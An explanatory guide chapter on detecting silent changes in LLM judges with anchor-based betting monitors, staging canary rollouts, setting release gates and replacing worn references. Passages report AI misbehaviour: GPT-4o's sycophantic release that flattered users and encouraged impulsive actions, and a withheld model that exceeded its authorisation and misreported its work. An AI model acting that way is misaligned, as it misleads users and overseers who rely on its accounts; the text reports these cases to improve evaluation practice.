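Re-scoring stored outputs helps only if the team knows its judge has changed. It may not know, because the provider of a hosted judge can put a new model behind the same name, or a colleague can edit a shared scoring prompt without telling anyone. If the average score on the summariser team's dashboard then falls from 7.6 to 7.1, the summaries may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter.

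### How a judge changes behind the same name

Some changes are publicly documented, but a team can easily miss them because its calls keep working. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Names such as gemini-flash-latest are designed to point to different models over time, and Google moved that one to a new model in January 2026 and again in May.

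A provider can change the model behind a name even when the name includes a date. In May 2025, Google redirected a model name ending in 03-25 to the 05-06 version, and its announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, told developers they didn't need to do anything. Developers complained in a forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, that they had received no warning. One posted a reply from the service in which the model_version field named the newer model. A team should log this field with every judge call, along with a hash of the scoring prompt.

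The field won't reveal a change if the provider alters the weights or the serving software but keeps the version name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and asked for a single token in reply, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour windows. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one replied that it makes changes regularly.

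The check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but it requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The check also can't detect an edit to the team's own scoring prompt, which it doesn't send, and it doesn't show whether the judge's scores have changed.

A change in results is weak evidence about its cause. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) measured how far the preferences an agent learned from a judge on one kind of task carried over to another. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge, the effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. Liu attributes this to a silent model update. A fault at the third-party proxy would explain the results at least as well,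 because both batches went through it and the effect returned on 27 June when Liu used a different gateway.

### Betting that the judge has changed

Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026) tests the judge on a fixed set of anchors with human labels. The judge scores every anchor once at the start. Then, after every few new outputs, the monitor draws an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. The anchors and their labels stay the same, so worse summaries or harder posts can't affect these scores, and only a change in the judge can shift them systematically.

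For each check, the monitor subtracts the human label from the judge's score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adds 1 to this gap and halves the result, which moves the range from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Let q be the average rescaled gap at the start and x the rescaled gap in the latest check. If x is usually above q, the judge has probably become more lenient.

To decide when the evidence is strong enough, Li uses a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each check multiplies its wealth by

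1 + λ(x − q),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before the check. If λ is 2 and x is 0.03 above q, the wealth grows by 6%. If x is 0.03 below q, it shrinks by 6%. A second bet, with q − x in place of x − q, makes money if the judge has become stricter. A cap on λ prevents the wealth from becoming negative.

If the judge hasn't changed, x equals q on average and the game is fair, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that choosing when to stop doesn't help either. If many gamblers each start with 1 and stop if they reach 200, their average wealth can't exceed 1, so at most one in 200 can get there. This is Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 200 in a fair game to 1/200. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces it to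 a 1939 theorem about a gambler trying to win a casino's entire capital.

The limit applies however long the game lasts, so the team can look at the wealth after every check. With five rubrics and two directions, the monitor runs ten bets at once. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, each bet can have a rate of only 0.5%, so the alarm threshold is 10/0.05 = 200.

Suppose the judge becomes more lenient by 0.6 marks out of ten, the same size as the first rise on the summariser team's chart. That is 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.03 after rescaling. If every check shows exactly this shift and λ is 2, the wealth after n checks is 1.06ⁿ. It passes 200 after log 200 / log 1.06 ≈ 91 checks. With one anchor for every five summaries, the alarm comes after about 455 summaries.

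Real gaps vary between anchors, which slows detection. A bet of 2 is also the largest allowed when q is 0.5, and a single extreme anchor could reduce the wealth to zero. Li's monitor instead sets λ from earlier checks by dividing the average difference from q by the average squared difference. If the rescaled gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15, the best constant bet is about 1.3, and the alarm goes off after roughly 275 checks, or 1,375 summaries.

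### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

A simpler monitor would run an ordinary significance test on the recent anchors at every check and raise an alarm whenever p fell below 0.05. Each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the test is repeated. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 looks at accumulating data with no real effect. At least one look gave p < 0.05 in 37.6% of the simulations, while betting methods raised a false alarm in about 2%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the rate can reach 100% if the testing never ends.

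Li compared the betting monitor with two alternatives on the same anchor checks. One was a rolling z-test, repeated after every check. The other was Page–Hinkley, a classical method that adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Li set this limit using 60 other streams with no change. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 (rated assistant responses), then for TL;DR (rated summaries of forum posts). Only alarms after the change count as detections.

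| Monitor | False alarms with no change | More lenient model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test was the fastest, but many of its alarms came before anything had changed. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low but usually missed the smaller change. Betting generally needs more data than a single test at a sample size fixed in advance, which is reasonable for a monitor that runs every day.

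### The guard window

The anchor monitor checks the strong judge and runs alongside a main monitor that watches the new outputs. In Li's main set-up, a cheap judge scores every output and the strong judge scores 30% of them. A separate betting process combines these scores and raises an alarm when the strong judge's scores appear to have fallen.

If the strong judge becomes stricter, both monitors may raise an alarm, and the main one may do so first. Li therefore makes the main alarm wait for a *guard window*, a fixed number of further outputs. The outcome is one of three verdicts:

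- **None:** neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- **System:** the main monitor has raised an alarm, and the anchor monitor has not done so by the end of the guard window.
- **Judge:** the anchor monitor has raised an alarm, either before the main monitor or within the guard window.

"System" covers the generator and everything that feeds it, including users' requests. With a guard window of 300 outputs, a main alarm at output 600 leads to a "system" verdict at output 900 unless the anchors raise an alarm before then. In one of Li's runs, the judge changed at output 300. The anchors raised an alarm at output 735, before the main monitor did at 1,098, so the verdict was "judge".

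A wider window delays system verdicts but can't cause more false anchor alarms, because the limit on those alarms holds at any window length. The verdicts were the same for windows of 50, 150 and 300 when nothing changed or when only output quality fell.

### Results for two judge changes

Li tested the method on two real changes in judge behaviour, both made deliberately. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the newer but smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale for every rubric except correctness on HelpSteer2, which fell slightly. The second change kept the same model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. This lowered scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, although the verbosity score on HelpSteer2 rose slightly.

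The experiments replayed stored scores in streams of 1,200 outputs and introduced the change after the first 300. Li ran each condition 60 times and allowed each monitor a false-alarm rate of 10%, which lowers the threshold for five rubrics from 200 to 100.

The smaller change, to the more lenient model, was detectable only with frequent anchor checks:

| Anchors | Checks | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
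|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 outputs | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 outputs | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 outputs | 100% | 83% |

No run led to a system verdict, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge can't trigger it. For the same reason, a lenient judge can hide a real decline in summary quality.

The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution, because it lowers the scores that the main monitor watches. Li ran 60 streams with only the new prompt and 60 in which the outputs also got worse. With 200 anchors and one check per five outputs, the method detected a problem in all 120, but sometimes gave the wrong verdict:

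| Guard window | System verdicts on HelpSteer2 | System verdicts on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Li describes the last TL;DR result as 240 out of 240, but the table covers only 120 runs. Seven of the ten remaining errors on HelpSteer2 came from streams in which the outputs had also got worse, so those verdicts were half right. Attribution was better on TL;DR because the new prompt shifted scores further there and the change showed up sooner in the anchors.

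If scoring every output with the strong judge costs 1.0, the cheap judge costs 0.125, the strong judge's sample 0.30 and the anchor checks 0.20, for a total of about 0.63. The 300-output window raised the total to between 0.68 and 0.71 for the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2. A version that used the strong judge sparingly and checked one anchor per 20 outputs cost 0.21 but missed most declines in output quality. These figures exclude the cost of human labels.

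### Where the method can fail

The anchors have to reveal a judge change before the main alarm's guard window ends. In another test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 with only 50 anchors, one check per 20 outputs and a window of 50. The verdict was wrongly "system" in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. A more sensitive main monitor makes the problem worse unless the team also checks anchors more often. On HelpSteer2, with the stricter prompt and one check per five outputs, raising the strong judge's share of outputs to 30% increased wrong verdicts from 3% to 33%.

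The anchors also have to include the kinds of output on which the judge changed. Li drew anchors and new outputs from the same datasets, but a real generator may produce summaries unlike any anchor. Code anchors, for example, would not have revealed the Mistral judge's collapse on research proposals. Even with suitable anchors, an average can hide shifts in opposite directions, like those Zhang and Yang found in the Gemma upgrade.

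Separate bets for each type of output can help, but they raise the threshold. Four types of post, five rubrics and two directions make 40 bets, which raises the threshold from 200 to 800. Suppose the judge shifts by 0.03 on medical posts only, and these make up a quarter of the anchors. With the same noise as before, a pooled monitor would need about 4,300 checks to find the shift, while separate bets would need about 1,400. If the shift affected all posts equally, the pooled monitor would need only 275. The team should therefore reserve separate bets for the types of post where an unnoticed change would do the most harm.

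Fixed anchors also can't reveal whether a fixed judge agrees less with people when the items it scores change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this *judge drift* and describes a system that responds by rewriting the judge's prompt, up to six times in 500 conversation turns. Each rewrite creates a new judge version, so a team using such a system should connect it to the anchor monitor. Otherwise the monitor will treat planned updates as silent changes.

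Li's experiments also don't show how the monitor behaves after months without a change. If it sets λ from its entire history, 2,000 checks without a change followed by 100 with a shift of 0.03 give an average difference of 0.0014, so the bet is far too small. Restarting the monitor each quarter would solve this, but at a 5% false-alarm rate per restart, the chance of a false alarm could reach 20% a year. Li's unchanged judge repeated its stored scores exactly, but a live judge's scores will vary, so the team should estimate the starting average, q, from several passes over the anchors.

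Finally, if the judge and the outputs change at about the same time, the verdict is "judge" by design, because, as Li explains, the main monitor's evidence comes from a judge that the team can no longer trust. The verdict therefore doesn't rule out a change in the generator.

### What to do after each verdict

The team can carry on after a "none" verdict, but the verdict doesn't prove that nothing has changed. When Li made only the outputs worse, the method missed the decline in 17 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 2 of 60 on TL;DR, so the team still needs its regular human labels on new summaries.

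After a "system" verdict, the team should first find out whether the posts or the summariser changed. It can run the previous summariser on a sample of recent posts and have the current judge score both sets of summaries. If the previous summariser's summaries score just as low, the posts have probably become harder. If they score higher, the new summariser is the more likely cause. People should also label some of the recent summaries, because the judge may be misjudging summaries of an unfamiliar kind of post even though it hasn't changed.

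After a "judge" verdict, the team should stop using the judge for training and release decisions, then look for the cause in the logged model versions, prompt hashes and raw replies. If the old version is still available, the team can restore it. Otherwise, the new version has to pass the same audit as a planned replacement.

The alarm also lags behind the change. With the more lenient model, the median delay was 498 outputs on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The team should use the logged anchor scores to estimate when the judge changed, then re-score the summaries from that point with whichever judge it decides to keep. It should also re-score some summaries from before the change to see whether the summariser got worse during the same period. If the team keeps the new judge, it has to remeasure q and restart both monitors before relying on the dashboard.

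## Rolling out a new generator or judge in stages

The summariser team's candidate summariser and candidate judge have passed their tests on stored material, but neither has handled live posts. If the team installed them everywhere at once, any remaining fault would reach every reader. Software engineers limit this risk with a *canary release*, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change. A small part of the service, the canary, runs the new version while the rest serves as the control, and engineers compare the two to help decide whether to continue the release.

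### What each stage can reveal

The small live share is one of five stages. Each can reveal problems that the one before it can't.

| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The new version runs on stored posts | Any loss on the reference, at no risk to readers |
| Shadow run | The new version processes live posts, but nobody uses its results | Faults on current posts, and cost and speed under real load |
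| Small live share | About 5% of readers get the new version | Readers' reactions, and severe faults in the complete system |
| Wider release | 10%, then 50%, then nearly everyone | Smaller losses, and faults that affect few readers |
| Retained group | A few per cent of readers stay on the old version | Slow effects, separated from changes in the posts or the readers |

A shadow run sends each live post to both the old and new summarisers, publishes the old one's summary and stores the new one's, so the team has a pair of summaries for every post. It can't show how readers would react to the new summaries. Google warns that the copied traffic can distort speed measurements if the two versions share a cache. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can only run in shadow with those actions disabled, so the run doesn't test them.

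OpenAI uses a related method called Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations using a candidate model before its release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested it on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is useful evidence about large changes but little evidence about small ones. A replay also can't show what a user would have written next, because the stored messages were replies to the old model.

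A new judge is easier to test in shadow than a new summariser, because its scores don't depend on readers' reactions. A shadow run shows which live summaries the judge would have published, but not how reliable its scores will remain under optimisation, since the optimiser doesn't yet receive them.

The small live share mainly tests for severe faults. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a fivefold rise in crashes as an example of what a small share can detect, and leaves subtler comparisons to the 10%, 50% and 100% stages. If the team summarises 2,000 posts a day and gives 5% of them to the new summariser, a fault that affects 3% of summaries has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the first day's 100 summaries, but a fault that affects 1% has only a 63% chance.

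The team has to measure each version separately. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, but this raises the overall error rate by only 1 percentage point. The two versions should also run at the same time. Comparing this week with last week mixes the release's effect with every other change in the traffic, and if the release is on a Monday, the comparison may be between working days and a weekend. Each reader should stay with one version, because an answer from one version can influence what that reader asks the other.

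The retained group continues this comparison after the release. It is most useful for changes that build up slowly, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time. The habit grew over later releases without visibly lowering any test score, though staff and users noticed it. Comparing each release only with the one before can miss this kind of change. Few teams will want to keep readers on a year-old model, but they can run the old model in shadow on a sample of live posts. That shows how the outputs have changed, but not how readers respond to them.

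### When both parts change

If the team wants to replace both the summariser and the judge, it should introduce them in this order:

1. Run the new judge in shadow on the old summariser's live output, while the old judge decides what to publish. The paired scores show the judge shift, and the candidate must also pass its audit.
2. Test the new summariser offline under the old judge and the reference, then run it in shadow.
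3. Give the new summariser a small live share and widen it in steps. The old judge still decides what to publish.
4. Wait until the team has its minimum sample and the new summariser has run for at least a full week.
5. Switch the judge, and keep the old one running in shadow until the two sets of scores overlap enough to connect the records.

Switching the summariser first is a sensible default, because the team can compare the new summariser's live scores with months of records from the same judge. The team should switch the judge first if the provider is about to withdraw the old one, or if the reference shows that the new summariser exploits the old judge's weaknesses. In the second case, the old judge would approve bad summaries for publication until it was replaced.

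Suppose the team ignores this order and switches both parts for everyone on the same Monday. Before the switch, it published 1,200 summaries a day and received 24 complaints, a rate of 2%. Afterwards, it publishes 1,600 and receives 64 complaints, or 4%. At least two explanations fit:

- **A lenient judge.** The new summariser is no worse than the old one, but the new judge publishes 400 summaries a day that the old judge would have blocked. Readers complain about 10% of those and 2% of the rest, which makes 40 + 24 = 64.
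- **A worse summariser.** The new summaries read more smoothly, so either judge would publish 1,600 of them, but readers complain about 4%, which also makes 64.

Restoring the old judge fixes the problem only in the first case. The team doesn't know which part to restore, so it has to roll back both. If the old judge is still available, the team could distinguish the two cases by running it on the 1,600 summaries. But the team couldn't learn from this how readers would have reacted to summaries that the new judge blocked and the old one would have published. It also has no control group, so it can't rule out that Monday's posts were harder to summarize.

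A team with enough traffic could randomly assign readers among the four combinations of old and new summariser and judge. This separates the two effects even when both changes start on the same day, but it quadruples the number of systems to watch. Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results.

### Setting the gates in advance

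A *gate* is a condition that a new version must meet before it moves to the next stage. The team sets it in advance because, once they have seen the results, they can easily find a reason why a particular loss doesn't matter.

Two decisions by OpenAI in autumn 2026 show the difference between stopping a rollout over a loss and accepting the loss. In September, the company withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model because improvement on one measure did not make up for failure on others. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users accurately what work it had done.

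In October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors on all six of the company's measures, and its length-adjusted score on the health benchmark HealthBench fell from 50.4 to 48.2. OpenAI published these results and released the model anyway. That may have been a reasonable trade, but outsiders can't tell whether the model passed a gate without knowing how large a loss OpenAI had agreed to accept beforehand.

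Suppose the summariser team will accept a loss of up to 2 points out of 100 on the reference. Releasing the new version unless it is significantly worse is a common but poor rule, because a worse version passes more easily when the test is small. If the paired differences between old and new have a standard deviation of 30 points, 100 posts give a standard error of 3. A measured drop is then significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level only if it exceeds 4.9 points. A summariser that is truly 4 points worse would pass about 62% of the time.

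The better gate requires evidence that the loss is smaller than the limit. For a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power, with no true difference between the versions, the number of paired posts is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and Δ the allowed loss. With σ = 30 and Δ = 2, this gives (2.487 × 15)², or about 1,390. The standard error is then 0.80 points, and the new summariser passes if its measured loss is less than 2 − 1.645 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7 points.

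| Allowed loss | Paired posts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,560 |
| 2 points | 1,390 |
| 3 points | 620 |
| 5 points | 220 |

The number of posts needed depends as much on the true difference as on the limit. If the new summariser is really 1 point better, 620 posts are enough to rule out a 2-point loss. If it is 1 point worse, which is still acceptable under the rule, the team needs 5,560.

On these numbers, the shadow run is better for measuring quality. At 2,000 posts a day, it produces 1,390 pairs in about 17 hours, though spreading the sample over a week covers the traffic better. In a live trial, each post gets only one summary, so the scores can't be paired. If individual scores also have a standard deviation of 30, a trial with a 5% share needs about 1,460 scored summaries from the new version and 19 times as many from the old. At 100 new summaries a day, collecting them takes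 more than two weeks.

The written gate for the summariser might look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowed loss on the reference | 2 points overall and 5 points on medical posts |
| Minimum sample | 1,390 paired posts, including at least 220 medical ones |
| Override | One named editor outside the summariser team, with written reasons, before the next stage begins |
| Immediate rollback | Any published summary that gives dangerous medical advice |
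| Rollback after a count | Ten or more complaints about the first 250 summaries published from the new version |
| Pause | An alarm from the monitor that checks the judge on anchors |

The count rule is designed to catch large rises in the complaint rate. If the rate is still 2%, ten or more complaints will occur by chance about 3% of the time. The rule will catch a rise to 8% about 99% of the time, but a rise to 4% only about half the time, so smaller rises have to be detected during the wider release.

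Adding more rules doesn't always make a release safer, because each rule can also raise false alarms. If a team checks 12 independent measures and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, 46% of harmless releases will fail at least one. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures and choosing those that best reflect problems users would notice. Standard thresholds also need adjustment. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool, suggests a pass mark of 95 as a starting point and tells teams to experiment with it. Teams should experiment on past releases, because adjusting the mark during a release defeats its purpose.

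### AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule

An early gate of this kind ran automatically inside a training loop. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and its best network so far generated the games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the system tested a new checkpoint against that network in 400 games after every 1,000 training steps. The checkpoint replaced the best network only if it won more than 55% of the games, a margin the researchers chose "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

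With 400 games and evenly matched players, the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The threshold is therefore two standard errors above an even result, and a checkpoint no better than the current network would pass about 2% of the time. The three-day run had 700,000 training steps, enough for about 700 checkpoints, so some could have been promoted by luck. The rule also rejected many small improvements. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 52% would pass about one time in ten, while one with 60% would almost always pass.

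The summariser team's gate is looser than AlphaGo Zero's, since it requires evidence only that the new version is not much worse, while AlphaGo Zero's required evidence of improvement. That evidence was easy to gather because games needed only computing time and the rules of Go provided a judge that never changed. Even so, each promotion changed the opponent. The researchers included matches against human professionals when rating the programs, because ratings from self-play alone would have been unrealistically high.

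AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that was updated continually, with the latest version generating the games. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 of 100 games. This shows that a self-play system can do very well without a gate, but not that removing the gate helped, because other parts of the method had also changed. A team can update freely in training because later updates can correct for the poor games a weak checkpoint produces, but it can still need a gate before release because a weak release reaches people.

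### OpenAI's GPT-4o release

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had passed most of its checks, then withdrew it within days because it had become *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In effect, OpenAI changed the training judge and other parts of the training recipe at the same time.

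Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

The live trial was a weaker check than it appeared because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model will score higher in both training and the trial. A larger trial would have estimated the approval rate more precisely without exposing this problem. An independent reference could have exposed it only if it measured sycophancy.

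OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday, which left little time to react. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Pausing at 10% for several days would have exposed far fewer of them, though a smaller audience might also have taken longer to report the problem.

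Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases, broader offline tests and better live trials, and promised to publish known limitations even for small updates. Most importantly, testers' impressions can now block a release even when the live trial looks good. This matters because no set of tests will cover every fault.

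### A prompt released alongside a new model

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes:

| Start | Change | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Reversed on 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning after an idle session | Fixed on 10 April |
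| 16 April | A prompt instruction limited the length of the agent's messages | Removed on 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, neither the company's internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems. The bug had already passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and two unrelated experiments hid it during testing. Finding its cause took more than a week.

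The third change is the clearest case of misleading evaluation. Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no loss on its chosen tests. It then released the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. By testing both models, the engineers could separate the instruction's effect from the new model's, which they could not do using complaints from live use.

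Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model for every prompt change, and has more of its staff use the exact public version. For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, it has added waiting periods and gradual rollouts. These steps would probably have limited the damage, but the tests still have to measure the right thing. In an earlier episode in 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers, and the company's evaluations missed that too. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in a passage quoted by Willison, gives as one reason that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer can therefore miss a fault that makes users' work slower and more frustrating.

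### What a rollback has to undo

To roll back quickly, the team needs a working copy of the old summariser and the old judge, with their prompts and settings. Rollback is fastest when the old system keeps running beside the new one, because the team then only has to redirect traffic. Google notes that this doubles the resources needed. The team should also practise rolling back before a release.

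In an improvement loop, restoring the old version isn't enough, because the new one may already have influenced later training. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread partly in this way. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also appeared without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the model-written answers it had reused as training data for GPT-5.5.

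OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the habit. The summariser team can prepare for a similar problem by recording which summariser wrote each training example and which judge version accepted it. If the team withdraws a judge, it can then find and remove the examples that judge accepted before training the next summariser.

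## Replacing a reference measure that no longer works

A gate that allows a 2-point loss on the reference protects readers only while the reference can still distinguish better summaries from worse ones. A frozen reference can lose this ability as the summariser, the posts and readers' expectations change. The summariser team will eventually need a new reference, and must switch to it without losing the team's record of progress.

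### Signs of wear

| Cause | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Scores near the ceiling | New summarisers score almost the same, but people still prefer some to others |
| New kinds of output | A growing share of live summaries resembles nothing in the reference |
| Leakage into training data | Scores rise much more on the reference's items than on newly written ones |
| Outdated labels | Fresh raters disagree with the stored labels, mostly in one direction |
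| Withdrawal of the model behind it | The provider announces a shutdown date, or replies carry another model's name |

Scores on a fixed test can reach the ceiling quickly. Wolfe notes in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* that new language models regularly saturate difficult tests. Suppose a summariser passes 388 of 400 items, or 97%. Its successor fixes six of the twelve failures and breaks one other item. Failures fall from twelve to seven, but the score rises by only 1.25 percentage points, and a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125.

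To check for leakage, the team needs newly written items and a summariser that predates any possible leak. Without the early summariser, the team couldn't tell whether the latest one scores lower on the new items because they are harder. If the early summariser scores 70 on the reference and 66 on the new items, while the latest scores 88 and 74, the gain is 18 points on the reference but only 8 on the new items. Up to 10 points of the apparent progress may therefore come from leakage or from repeated selection on the reference.

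To check for outdated labels, raters can mark a random sample of anchors again without seeing the old marks. Differences in both directions are mostly noise. If several groups of raters all give long summaries lower marks than the stored ones, readers' preferences have probably changed. One group isn't enough to show this, because raters' standards can drift within weeks.

Individual items can also be faulty. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a test based on the assumption that more capable models answer a sound item correctly at least as often as less capable ones. The test flags an item for review when results depart from this pattern by more than chance would explain. With a 5% threshold, it could still flag about 20 of 400 sound items, so someone should read the flagged items before deleting any.

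### When a provider withdraws the judge

OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview was the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2.0 and the first version of Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks for open-ended answers. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 26 September 2025 and shut it down on 26 March 2026. It shut down gpt-4-0314, Arena-Hard's original comparison model, the same day. Losing the comparison model did little harm because its answers are saved in a file. But without the judge, most teams can no longer score a new model the way the original leaderboards did.

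The shutdown date depended on where a team ran the judge. Microsoft had planned to start upgrading deployments of the same model on its own service to a version of GPT-4o as early as March 2025. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, existing workflows on that automation platform might still show the old model's name while sending requests to GPT-4.1. OpenAI's list gives the model a second shutdown date, 23 October 2026, but someone in the developer forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it had already been removed in March. A team should therefore test the judge itself rather than rely on a label or a published date.

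OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models. It scheduled a large group of models, including GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and o4-mini, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and another group, including o3 and the first GPT-5 models, for 11 December 2026. A judge fine-tuned on OpenAI's service becomes unavailable when its base model is shut down. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform and stored prompt objects for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so a team that kept its judge's prompt only there needed to copy it elsewhere before then.

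### The 1986 reading anomaly

A well-known warning about changing a reference comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils to compare each new group with earlier ones. In 1986, reading scores at ages 9 and 17 appeared to have fallen steeply in two years. As Rothman reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988), officials doubted the result because scores looked normal for 13-year-olds and in other subjects. State officials and test publishers had seen no similar fall. NAEP delayed its report and considered many explanations, including the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* on a day of testing.

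*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had described several changes to the test: a new definition of age eligibility, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and an assessment covering four subjects. A review panel later found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The panel blamed the design for the decline in scores (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*), but one member, Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and that a shift away from phonics had hurt weaker readers. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a drop.

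Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not estimate the effect of the design changes from the existing data. To separate a change in pupils from a change in the test, they needed scores from pupils in one year who had taken both versions, or from two comparable groups that had each taken one. The summariser team lacked equivalent scores when it changed its judge.

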